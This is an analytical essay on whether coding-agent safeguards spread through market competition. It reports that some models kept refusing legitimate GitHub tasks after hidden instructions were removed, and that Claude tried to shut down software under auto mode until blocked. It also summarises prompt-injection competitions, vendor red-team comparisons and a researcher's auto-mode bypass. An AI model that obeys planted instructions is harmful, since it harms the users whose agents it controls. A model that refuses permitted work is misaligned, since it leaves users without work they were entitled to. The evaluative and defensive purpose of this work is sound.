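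Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic is winning the race he warns about. Anthropic did once act on the objection. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company held back the first Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay hurt it commercially.

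Coding agents make the objection more pressing. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. Much of that work is programming. A coding agent with safeguards good enough to keep it from ever deleting a file by mistake may still help its users build more powerful models sooner.

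Defenders answer that others will build the technology anyway. Amodei argues that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. He presents the race to the top as a middle way. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown without global coordination could let the "least cautious" developers catch up.

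A second answer is that a careful leader can slow the others down. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which competition rewards cutting corners, but when one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too. But the commitment has to be credible, and Anthropic weakened its own when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

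Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without government help. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a company that pushes too far ahead of it exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and if the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Holding back is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and can't react to each other.

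The restraint in this model depends on the prospect of a disaster that would hurt every company. An agent that deletes one customer's database barely hurts a rival's profits and may even win the rival a customer. So fear of a common catastrophe could slow the development of frontier models without giving anyone much reason to keep a permission prompt.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's entry sped up the development of coding agents. OpenAI released Codex CLI so soon after Claude Code that it had probably begun work before Claude Code came out. That weakens both the charge that Anthropic started the race and the claim that its example shaped what OpenAI built. The defenders' strongest evidence would be a rival that was going to release an agent anyway and added a safeguard because the first mover had one.

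### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, and the answers may differ from one safeguard to the next.

The race to the top depends on customers being able to tell a safer agent from a less safe one. Pessimists expect customers to notice a safeguard's interruptions every day but never the accidents it prevents. Supporters of rules would have someone other than the customer check the agents, which requires tests that measure how much protection the safeguards provide.

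Optimists expect companies to quickly copy safety features that are easy to build, especially if the first mover publishes its code. Pessimists worry less about building a feature than about keeping it, because a prompt that takes a day to write can annoy users for years. Rules matter most for safeguards that are too expensive for a company to adopt unless its rivals must adopt them too.

Large buyers such as banks may insist on safety, but the people whose data the agent handles usually have no say in the purchase. If most of the harm falls on those people, even well-informed buyers will demand too little safety.

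The pessimists' model holds only if a company can win customers by dropping a safeguard. It may win none by dropping a sandbox that spares users approval prompts. If a safeguard has to interrupt users, its survival depends on customers insisting on it or a rule requiring it.

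## A test for whether a rival will copy and keep a safety feature

A rival that cares only about profit can fold this disagreement into one calculation. Copying a safety feature pays when

*N*·*m*·*v*·*d* + *p* > *c* + *N*·*m*·*f*

where

- *N* is the number of buyers the rival competes for
- *m* is what each buyer is worth to the rival, in dollars
- *v* is the share of buyers who can tell whether the feature is there
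- *d* is the share of those buyers who choose a product by it
- *p* is the penalty the rival expects for lacking the feature, such as a fine
- *c* is the cost of building the feature
- *f* is the share of buyers who leave because the feature is inconvenient.

The left side is what the rival gains by having the feature, and the right side is what it loses. Optimists expect *v* and *d* to be large, pessimists expect *f* to be large, and supporters of rules want to raise *p*.

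The market part of the formula follows a standard idea in the economics of product safety. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the hypothetical example of a $25 chainsaw guard that saves the chainsaw's owner $100 in accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay for the guard, so the manufacturer includes it. The manufacturer has much less reason to include it if buyers don't know what it does.

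### An invented example

Suppose a rival sells a coding agent in a market of 100,000 buyers worth $200 each, or $20 million in all. One buyer in ten can tell whether an agent has a certain safeguard, and one in five of those buyers chooses an agent because it has the safeguard. Adding it would win the rival 2% of the market, or $400,000. The safeguard costs $300,000 to build and drives away 3% of buyers, who are worth $600,000. Copying it would bring in $400,000 and cost $900,000, and no rule requires it, so the rival doesn't copy it.

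The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Gain | Cost | Does the rival copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $900,000 | No |
| *v* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| *p* rises from 0 to $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| *f* falls from 0.03 to 0 | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| *c* falls from $300,000 to 0 | $400,000 | $600,000 | No |

The last row is relevant to Anthropic's decision to publish the code of its sandbox. Free code removes the cost of building the feature, but it can't make up for a feature that loses more buyers than it wins. It does help when the inconvenience is milder, because a rival can then copy the feature and tolerate losing almost 2% of buyers, compared with less than 0.5% if it has to pay for the work.

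The number of buyers a rival has also matters. If the safeguard drove away only 1% of buyers, it would bring in a net $200,000, which is too little to cover the building cost. A rival with twice as many buyers would net $400,000 and go ahead. But if a feature loses more buyers than it wins, having more buyers increases the loss.

The row with no inconvenience helps explain a recent result that seems to favor the optimists. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing companies that build products on one provider's language model. Each company pays for the accidents its own product causes, so a safer product is cheaper to run and takes sales from the others. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit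 of a safer model. However, Tsoy assumes that more safety investment never makes the language model less useful, which amounts to setting *f* to zero. The analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. It therefore fits a better-trained model more closely than it fits a permission prompt.

### Keeping a feature is a different decision

Once the rival has built the feature, it can't get *c* back. Leaving maintenance aside, it does better to keep the feature if

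*N*·*m*·*v*·*d* + *p* > *N*·*m*·*f*

With no penalty, this reduces to *v*·*d* > *f*, meaning the feature has to win more buyers than it loses. In the invented example it wins 2% and loses 3%, so a rival would remove the feature even if it had got it for free. If the feature lost only 1%, a rival wouldn't pay to build it but would keep it if it already had it.

Uncertainty widens this gap between building and keeping. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculated that when prices move unpredictably, the price that justifies entering a market is well above the price that justifies leaving it, even if the company's unrecoverable costs are small. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that real companies put off investments that look profitable and then stick with businesses that lose money. A rival might likewise delay copying a safeguard that is barely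 worthwhile, and keep one that has just stopped being worthwhile. But the gap is probably narrower for a software default than for a factory, because a company can switch a default off in one update and back on in the next.

A rival's reasons for keeping a safety feature can also change after launch. Press coverage may make a new safeguard easy to notice for a few weeks, while users' irritation with its prompts builds up over months. A rival could sensibly copy the feature and then drop it months later, so the number of companies that have released it doesn't show whether it will last.

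The calculation also differs between offering a feature and making it the default. Buyers who dislike an optional safeguard can leave it off, so *f* is close to zero. In the invented example, the rival would build the option because it would gain $400,000 at a cost of $300,000. Making it the default would bring back the $600,000 loss, so the rival would leave it off by default unless doing otherwise attracted many more buyers than the option did. In a market like this one, many companies would offer safeguards as options, but few would turn them on by default.

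### Which conditions can replace one another

The test multiplies visibility by demand because a safeguard wins sales only if buyers can see it and care about safety. The penalty for omitting the safeguard is added separately, because a large enough penalty will make a rival copy and keep it even when buyers can't see it. A more convenient design needs less visibility, demand or penalty.

With airbags, several terms changed at once. *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles*, a US government background paper, reported an official estimate that if the law required automatic protection in crashes, 99% of new cars would have automatic seat belts and 1% would have airbags. Manufacturers had apparently concluded that most buyers wouldn't pay for airbags, whatever they said they preferred.

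*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history backed by an insurers' institute that had campaigned for airbags, describes how they spread. Insurers began to offer discounts for cars with airbags. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make them standard equipment, and Ford followed a month later with one of its models. A federal rule requiring automatic protection took full effect for 1990 models. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, both drivers walked away, and Chrysler advertised the crash on television. About 27% of new cars had a driver's airbag in 1990, and by the 1994 model year 91% of car models had one.

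Mannering and Winston (1995) attribute the spread of airbags to the market. They found that buyers became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends, and they doubt that the regulation was worth much. Demand probably explains why airbags beat automatic belts, since either would have satisfied the rule. But buyers could learn from crashes only once enough cars had airbags, and the rule had given manufacturers an incentive to install them. It seems that a penalty helped start the spread, and visibility and demand then sustained it. Airbags spread in Europe, where no rule required them, after car magazines reported that they saved lives.

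Table saws, by contrast, show that a safety feature can be easy to demonstrate and still fail to spread. According to Adler, then a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, an inventor developed a brake that acts within milliseconds and leaves the user with a small cut instead of an amputation. It won awards, but he spent several years failing to license it to saw manufacturers and started his own company, SawStop, in 2004. A federal rule could have forced other manufacturers to adopt similar protection, but ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that the government abandoned it. Competitors had objected to higher prices and a possible SawStop monopoly, since its key patent lasts until 2033. The cost of copying a safety feature can therefore include licenses as well as engineering.

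Penalties matter most where buyers have little information or don't suffer the harm. Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products, because the media, buyers and regulators already watch them closely. By that reasoning, liability would improve the safety of an obscure connector more than that of a leading coding agent. They find a stronger case for liability when the victims aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

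### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality treats the other companies' choices as fixed, but a convention may become more attractive as it spreads. Users get used to it, and a product without it starts to look careless. In the invented example, suppose *d* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 once half the market has the safeguard. The gain is then $1 million, more than the $900,000 cost, so the remaining rivals copy a feature that lost money for the first rival to copy it. These network effects make early adopters more important than the inequality implies. If companies begin to drop the feature, the same effects can lead others to drop it too.

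It also leaves out reputation, which can turn one accident into a loss across a whole company. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the brand's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Polinsky and Shavell expect large companies to be especially careful about reputation because they sell many products and plan far ahead. But a company can protect its reputation only against risks it knows about. As Askell and colleagues point out, a company that misjudges its product's safety will invest too little in safety even if its customers care about it.

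Liability after an accident is hard to include in the test because it can either encourage or discourage copying. A court might award damages because a product lacked a known safeguard. But Salon (2013) reported that court records showed saw manufacturers also worried that they would face claims over their conventional saws if a way to prevent severe injuries caught on. Similarly, a maker of agents that adds a strong safeguard might help customers argue that last year's version was defective.

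Finally, buyers respond to their beliefs about safety, which may be wrong. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, though a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. People pay far more for bottled water than for tap water because they think it is purer. A safeguard could therefore satisfy the inequality and spread to every product without protecting anyone.

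### What evidence would settle each condition

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see the feature (*v*) | Buyers who compare two products can say which one has it | Buyers guess, or find out only after an accident | The vendor describes it in its documentation |
| Buyers choose by it (*d*) | Contracts, prices or sales change when a product gains or loses it | Sales stay the same after a change that buyers knew about | People say in surveys that they value safety |
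| Lacking it brings a penalty (*p*) | Regulators or courts make companies pay for lacking it | Companies sell without it for years and pay nothing | Politicians propose a law, or companies sign a pledge |
| It is cheap to copy (*c*) | Small companies build it quickly | Companies that want it still lack it, or need an expensive license | The first mover calls it easy |
| It drives few buyers away (*f*) | Customers keep paying after it becomes the default | Customers leave and give it as the reason | Users complain about it or switch it off |

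Surveys are weak evidence, as the carmakers understood, because people give up nothing by answering. Switching a feature off is also weak evidence, because the company still keeps the customer. The same feature can also attract some buyers and repel others. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, a 2012 paper based on used cars, estimated that a sizable share of buyers placed a negative value on airbags, probably because they distrusted them. Researchers therefore need to measure *d* and *f* separately.

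If sales stay flat after a vendor adds a safeguard, buyers may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed and not cared. The vendor could find out which by telling a random half of its prospective customers about the safeguard and comparing what the two halves buy. Better labels or public tests might be enough if the informed half chose differently; otherwise, only a penalty or a more convenient design would help.

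The best evidence that a company will keep a safeguard would be that it left the safeguard on by default after a close rival removed its own, even though no rule required the safeguard.

### Telling copying from parallel invention

Even if every condition holds, the second company may have had the idea on its own. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams invented almost all of them independently at about the same time. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* argues that much of the accepted evidence that governments learn from each other's policies could have come from governments that learned only from their own experience. Independent invention is the natural starting assumption for a safeguard as obvious as asking before deleting files.

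In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (reproduced by Digital Law Online), a US appeals court reasoned that programmers working separately may well arrive at the same efficient design, so a shared efficient design is poor evidence of copying. It told judges to set aside whatever efficiency, outside constraints or common practice would explain, and to compare what was left. If we apply that method to agents, we exclude Claude Code's and Codex's shared use of Apple's Seatbelt from the comparison but keep arbitrary details, such as the names of settings.

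Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's hooks, which let users run their own scripts at set points in an agent's work, have exactly the same event names as Claude Code's. They also found that the developers of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, credit Codex in their source code for its "smart approvals". The Hermes credit is the more useful evidence here because it concerns an approval feature. In that case, the company being copied was OpenAI. Barbaste and colleagues also found that agents from many makers match Anthropic's published advice on building them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the makers had followed the advice or solved the same problems independently, and they suggested interviewing the engineers.

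A rival may copy a safety feature for reasons other than competition on safety. Codex can import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings, for example, so OpenAI may have copied the hook names just to make switching easier. To show a race to the top, researchers would need evidence of competitive pressure on safety, such as a rival's internal record that it lost a contract because it lacked a safeguard and then decided to build one.

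## Can buyers see which agent is safer?

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad (the lemons), but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

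Makers of agents decide how good their product is, but they face a similar problem. Suppose a carefully secured agent costs $220 a year to supply and is worth $300 to a buyer, while a carelessly secured one costs $80 and is worth $120. If buyers can tell them apart, the careful maker can earn up to $80 per sale and the careless one up to $40. If buyers can't, and guess that half the agents on sale are carefully secured, they will pay at most the average value, $210, for any of them. The careful maker then loses at least $10 on each sale, while the careless maker can earn up to $130. Every maker now has a reason to be careless, and once buyers realize this, they will pay no more than $120.

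Akerlof also pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licenses can keep such a market going, because they give buyers something to rely on besides their own judgment. Buyers of agents have developers' disclosures and a growing number of published tests.

### Prompts are easy to see, but attack rates aren't

Developers can see an agent's permission prompts and look up whether its sandbox is on by default. But nobody can tell from ordinary use how often a prompt injection would succeed against an agent, and even the victim of an attack may not find out.

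*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent was reading. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded against all 13 models, in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. An agent's log could reveal the harmful action, but logs are usually too long and complex for people to inspect. A buyer can therefore learn less about an agent's safety from a year of apparently trouble-free use than they could about a car's.

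Visible features can also mislead buyers. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands that permission prompts showed them, so a buyer who takes frequent prompts as a sign of safety may choose the weaker product. In the test's terms, *v* can be large for the prompt and close to zero for the protection it gives. Unless somebody measures that protection and publishes the result, buyers will pay for the prompt even if it protects them very little.

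### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what a diligent buyer could have learned about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The agents, chosen from 95 candidates, can do general-purpose work and include Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using documentation, websites, papers, demos and correspondence with developers, but they didn't test the agents. A second annotator checked each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, though only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

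Eight of the index's 45 fields cover safety, including guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. Safety fields make up less than a fifth of the index but account for well over half of its missing information. Agents for business workflows had the most safety information missing (66%), and chat agents, a group that includes Claude Code, had the least (44%). This counts against the idea that corporate buyers force vendors to be open about safety, although these buyers may receive unpublished documents under contract.

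Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, documents in which developers report how they tested a system. For many of the other agents, buyers could read only a report on the underlying model, which leaves out the tools and permissions that let a model's mistake cause damage. The index documents third-party testing for only three products (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

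A company may test its agent carefully and keep the results to itself, so an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed an absence. A full row doesn't prove that an agent is safe, either. Claude Code is also one of eight agents for which the index lists security incidents or concerns, perhaps because more researchers examine it.

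Economic theory gives some reason to expect more openness. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that sellers with the best results will publish them, which makes buyers suspicious of everyone else. The next-best sellers then publish too, until only the worst stay silent. But this works only if buyers notice when a seller publishes nothing, and can check and compare what the others publish. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, so the process had barely started.

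The largest labs published results, but buyers could not easily compare them. VentureBeat described what three of them disclosed about prompt injection for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic published attack success rates for different kinds of use, ranging from 0% to 78.6%, and showed how they changed over up to 200 attempts. OpenAI published only benchmark scores, and Google only relative improvements. Because Anthropic published the most alarming number, a buyer who skimmed these documents could easily have concluded that its model was the most dangerous, which gives developers a reason to disclose less.

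### Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code and Codex

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex. It had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack both agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

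| Product and models | Attacks that succeeded with automated review | Attacks that succeeded with checks switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

With automated review, 42 of 720 attack attempts on Codex succeeded. Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In Claude Code, almost no attacks would have worked even without auto mode, so most of the gap between the two products must come from the models. A buyer who chose Claude Code because of this table would be rewarding Anthropic mainly for how it trains its models and only slightly for its automated review, so rivals would have little reason to copy auto mode.

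Anthropic paid for the test and used it to argue for making auto mode the default, so the public might never have seen an unfavorable result. Trajectory Labs also gave both agents the same simple set of MCP tools for connecting to the browser, in place of the extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. This put the models on an equal footing but excluded any safeguards built into those extensions, and Anthropic itself advised reading the results as a measurement of the models. The test covered the versions available on July 17, but OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before the results came out. Anthropic acknowledged that this update could change the results.

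The attacks probably didn't favor Claude. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and related models tend to share weaknesses. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model that beat Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist whatever had worked on Opus 4.7.

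A result of zero also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Ten runs of the same scenario are much alike, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 scenarios than to 720 runs. If 4% of all such scenarios could defeat an agent, a random sample of 72 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied directly, but four days earlier it had added its own results to the system card for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded against Sol, compared with an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content an agent processes. The second figure isn't far from the 5.83% that Anthropic published, but the tests were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

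Willison responded the next day that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Within three weeks, his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got Claude Code to run malicious software with auto mode on. Rehberger said this worked in 80% of his attempts. In a few runs, auto mode blocked Claude's attempts to shut the software down. Willison later added a reader's correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed instructions planted by the attacker. Anthropic's figure of zero could therefore still be correct, but it covers only one way of attacking an agent.

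### Comparisons by other researchers

Two academic papers, from August and October 2026, also compare the products, though with older models. *Beyond the Payload* measures how often agents fall for malicious content planted in a software project. *AutoRedClaw* uses an automated attacker and a set of standard prompt injections.

| Comparison | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Payload*, when the user asks the agent to run tests | 12.5% (Sonnet 4.6) | 51.3% (GPT-5.4), 45.0% (GPT-5.5) |
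| *Beyond the Payload*, when the user asks it to set up the project | 5.6% (Sonnet 4.6) | 31.0% (GPT-5.4), 25.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| *AutoRedClaw*, standard prompt injections | 16.7% (Sonnet 4.5) | 23.3% (GPT-5.4) |

Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code in every row, as they did in the Trajectory Labs test, and Claude models also had the lowest rates in the competition. The ranking is therefore probably real for these generations of models, but the size of the lead is much less certain. *Beyond the Payload* puts Codex's rate at about four times Claude Code's on the first task, and *AutoRedClaw* at only 1.4 times. If *AutoRedClaw* used 30 standard injections, as it did for its other attack types, the two agents differed by only two cases, which could easily be chance.

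*Beyond the Payload* also reports results for OpenCode, another coding agent, running the same GPT-5.4 model as Codex. On the test-running task, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time in OpenCode and 51.3% in Codex. The harness made more than a fourfold difference, whereas the models explained most of the gap in Anthropic's comparison. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's score applies to every agent built on it. The success rate also varied with the user's wording, from 17.5% to 37.5% when users asked Codex with GPT-5.4 to set up a project.

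An agent may also have a low attack success rate because it stops working. Under attack in *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code finished only 36.7% of its tasks, compared with 70% for Codex. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a November study of real hidden instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, returned no answer in 16 and 22 of 43 runs, respectively. Some of these refusals continued after the researchers had removed the hidden text. A buyer needs to know both the share of attacks that fail and the share of legitimate work that gets done, but Anthropic's table gives only the first.

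Scores depend on the attacker too. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A buyer could therefore judge the same model fairly safe or badly exposed, depending on which test they had read.

### The measurement gap

Anthropic described this problem in its March 2026 submission to CAISI, before it published its comparison. It wrote that agent security was improving but that there was "no agreed-upon way to measure by how much". Companies in regulated sectors want to use agents, it argued, but can't decide which risks to accept without a standard way to find out how prompt injection would affect their own uses. Existing benchmarks mostly test models on their own, against artificial attacks, in settings unlike real deployments. A realistic assessment takes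 custom engineering each time, so few companies do one, and the results are hard to compare.

Anthropic also wrote that good tests would encourage a race to the top by making security improvements "legible and comparable". This implies that an important condition for the race was still missing for agents. Even the large customers that Anthropic counts on to demand security have to take the vendor's word for it if they can't measure it, which is the situation Akerlof described.

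Anthropic argued that the harness and the execution environment, such as a sandbox, determine how much harm an agent can do when something goes wrong, and that most testing neglects them. Yet when advising the government on what to measure, it suggested that standard tests suit the model better, because safeguards in the product vary too much and change too fast. That is a practical reason, but most safety conventions are in the harness. Official tests limited to models would help buyers see which company trains the more resistant model, but the conventions would remain about as hard to judge as before. Anthropic also asked for reusable test environments that resemble real deployments, which would do more to help buyers judge the conventions.

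Official bodies had done some of this work. In January 2025, CAISI concluded from its own experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be shared and to adapt as attackers do. It later helped analyze the competition data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* noted that the models differed sharply and that such comparisons can inform users choosing a model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers hid the models' names from participants, which makes these figures fairer than most. But the competition tested models in prepared scenarios, not finished products, and gave attackers more information than real ones usually have.

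The UK government's library of AI evaluations includes *CodeIPI*, an open test of whether coding agents resist hidden instructions. It has 35 samples with hidden instructions and 10 without. Anyone can run it, but it tests the model inside a simple generic agent, so it can't measure what the safeguards in Claude Code or Codex add.

In October 2026, CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document offers voluntary advice, mainly to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. In November, NIST (2026), the center's parent standards institute, published a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defenses against them, with comments open until December 18. A common vocabulary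 makes a common test easier to write, but neither document helps a buyer choose between two agents.

There are also private rankings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, ranks four leading models under identical conditions by how much an attacker would have to spend to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted every attack. The ranking measures resistance to users who misuse a model, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. It therefore can't show which of those two models is safer for its owner, though a buyer who sees the word "security" could easily think it does.

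PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to what a corporate buyer needs, since it tests models on long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. But PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in making agents look vulnerable, just as developers have an interest in making their own agents look safe. It advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks.

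### How far the condition held

By late 2026, buyers of coding agents could see part of what they needed to compare safety. They could try an agent to see whether it asked for permission, and read the documentation to learn about its sandbox and automated review. A company with a security team could also have learned from published tests that Claude Code had a better record than Codex against prompt injection, though the margin was uncertain and the added resistance may have meant less finished work. A freelance developer was unlikely to read these tests. Even a security team had to rely on results that quickly went out of date. The November study of GitHub used a later generation of Claude models than the August comparison, and it warned that deployed agents may run older or smaller models than those it tested.

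Where buyers can't compare products, they may rely on reputation, as they do on brand names in Akerlof's account. Anthropic may well benefit, since it discloses more than most developers and did well in several tests. But buyers who choose by reputation reward a company's overall image. A rival that loses a customer this way learns to look safer, and may respond by publishing a system card or a favorable benchmark result rather than building a better sandbox.

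Buyers can see much less of the tools they connect to an agent. In the competition, 4.82% of attacks succeeded when agents used tools such as email or shopping services, compared with 2.51% in coding scenarios. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support MCP, so the problem extends well beyond Anthropic's products. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers, because different companies control the model, the harness and the tools.

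Testing a connector once wouldn't be enough. Anthropic told CAISI that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change how it behaves after a user has approved it, and that the agent has no way to tell. A tool installed on the user's own machine is easier to judge, because the user can keep using a version that somebody has inspected. Separate safety scores would also miss the ways connectors affect one another. An instruction hidden in a support ticket, read through one connector, might make the agent send a file through the mail connector. Ten connectors allow 90 such pairings, in which one supplies the instruction and another carries it out.

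Anthropic's directory of reviewed connectors is a partial remedy, similar to a license. It separates reviewed connectors from unreviewed ones, but a remote tool can still change after the review. Anthropic asked NIST to describe what users should be able to expect before they connect an agent to a tool that can act for them, which suggests no such description existed. Until one exists, a developer who spends a month securing a connector will have trouble charging more than one who spends an afternoon, since most users see only a name and a list of functions.

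## How cheaply can rivals copy the features?

If a safeguard takes almost no work to build, a rival may add it even though few buyers can judge it. *Harness Engineering* is the best record of what rivals have built. For that paper, Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents and compared eight of them with versions from about three months earlier.

### The source-code study

Four of the agents come from companies that also make models: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects, ranging in size from tiny Mini-SWE-Agent to Hermes, which has about 642,000 lines of code. One of the seven, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that hands coding work to other agents. Barbaste and colleagues picked a fixed version of each agent, usually a July 2026 release, and described how it handled each part of the harness. They also kept the code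 from an April edition of the study, so they could see what had changed.

The study acknowledges that Claude Code is the weak point in its comparison. Claude Code's source isn't public, so the study used a copy that had been circulating since March 2026. No newer copy was available, so even the tables dated July describe Claude Code as it was in March, and the before-and-after comparison covers only the other seven agents. Volunteers used the same exposed code to write Claw Code, an imitation in other programming languages. Rivals could presumably study Anthropic's permission checks line by line too, which may have made copying easier during the months the study covers.

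Barbaste and colleagues read the code but didn't run the agents against each other. They used Claude Code to help with analysis and drafting, though they say they checked the findings against the code. They also corrected several mistakes from the April edition, such as the wrong language for Codex's command rules. They may have missed some features in April that look new in July.

Some of the apparent spread comes from a change in which agents were covered. For example, the reported number of agents with checkpoints, which save a project's files so that the user can undo the agent's changes, rose from one to three. But the two added agents, Hermes and OpenCode, weren't in the April edition, so they may have had checkpoints all along. For the features below, the makers' own changelogs and announcements are a better guide to who came first.

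### Read-only planning modes

In a planning mode, the agent can look through a project and propose a plan but can't change the code until the user approves. Adding this mode takes little new code if the agent already has permission rules. OpenCode blocks all edits except those to the plan and adds a reminder to the model's instructions. Gemini CLI still gives the model the full list of tools but lets it use only the read-only ones.

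Claude Code had a plan mode by June 24, 2025, when Anthropic's changelog listed improvements to it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, two of the four model makers' tools had a planning mode in April 2026 and all four had one in July. They describe Codex's new "Plan" setting as modeled on Claude Code's.

But OpenAI already offered the protection. wal.sh's *CLI Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, shows that in April users could start Codex in a read-only sandbox. OpenAI then added only a more comfortable way to plan. Users also like planning for reasons unrelated to safety, such as catching a misunderstanding before the agent spends an hour on it. In the test, *f* is therefore close to zero.

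### Hooks that can block an action

The hook that matters most for safety runs a user's script just before the agent uses a tool, and can block that use. A bank could write a script that blocks every command naming its production database. The harness only has to run the script and act on its result, while the customer writes the policy. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, comes with an example of such a check that is about 80 lines long.

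Claude Code had hooks by July 3, 2025, when Anthropic split an event called Stop into Stop and SubagentStop. Later that month it added PreCompact, UserPromptSubmit and SessionStart. OpenAI's Codex had at least one hook event by March 27, 2026, according to *Codex CLI in 2026* (Vaughan, 2026), from a blog about the product. OpenAI moved hooks from experimental to stable on April 23, according to *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026). So OpenAI seems to have been most of a year behind Anthropic.

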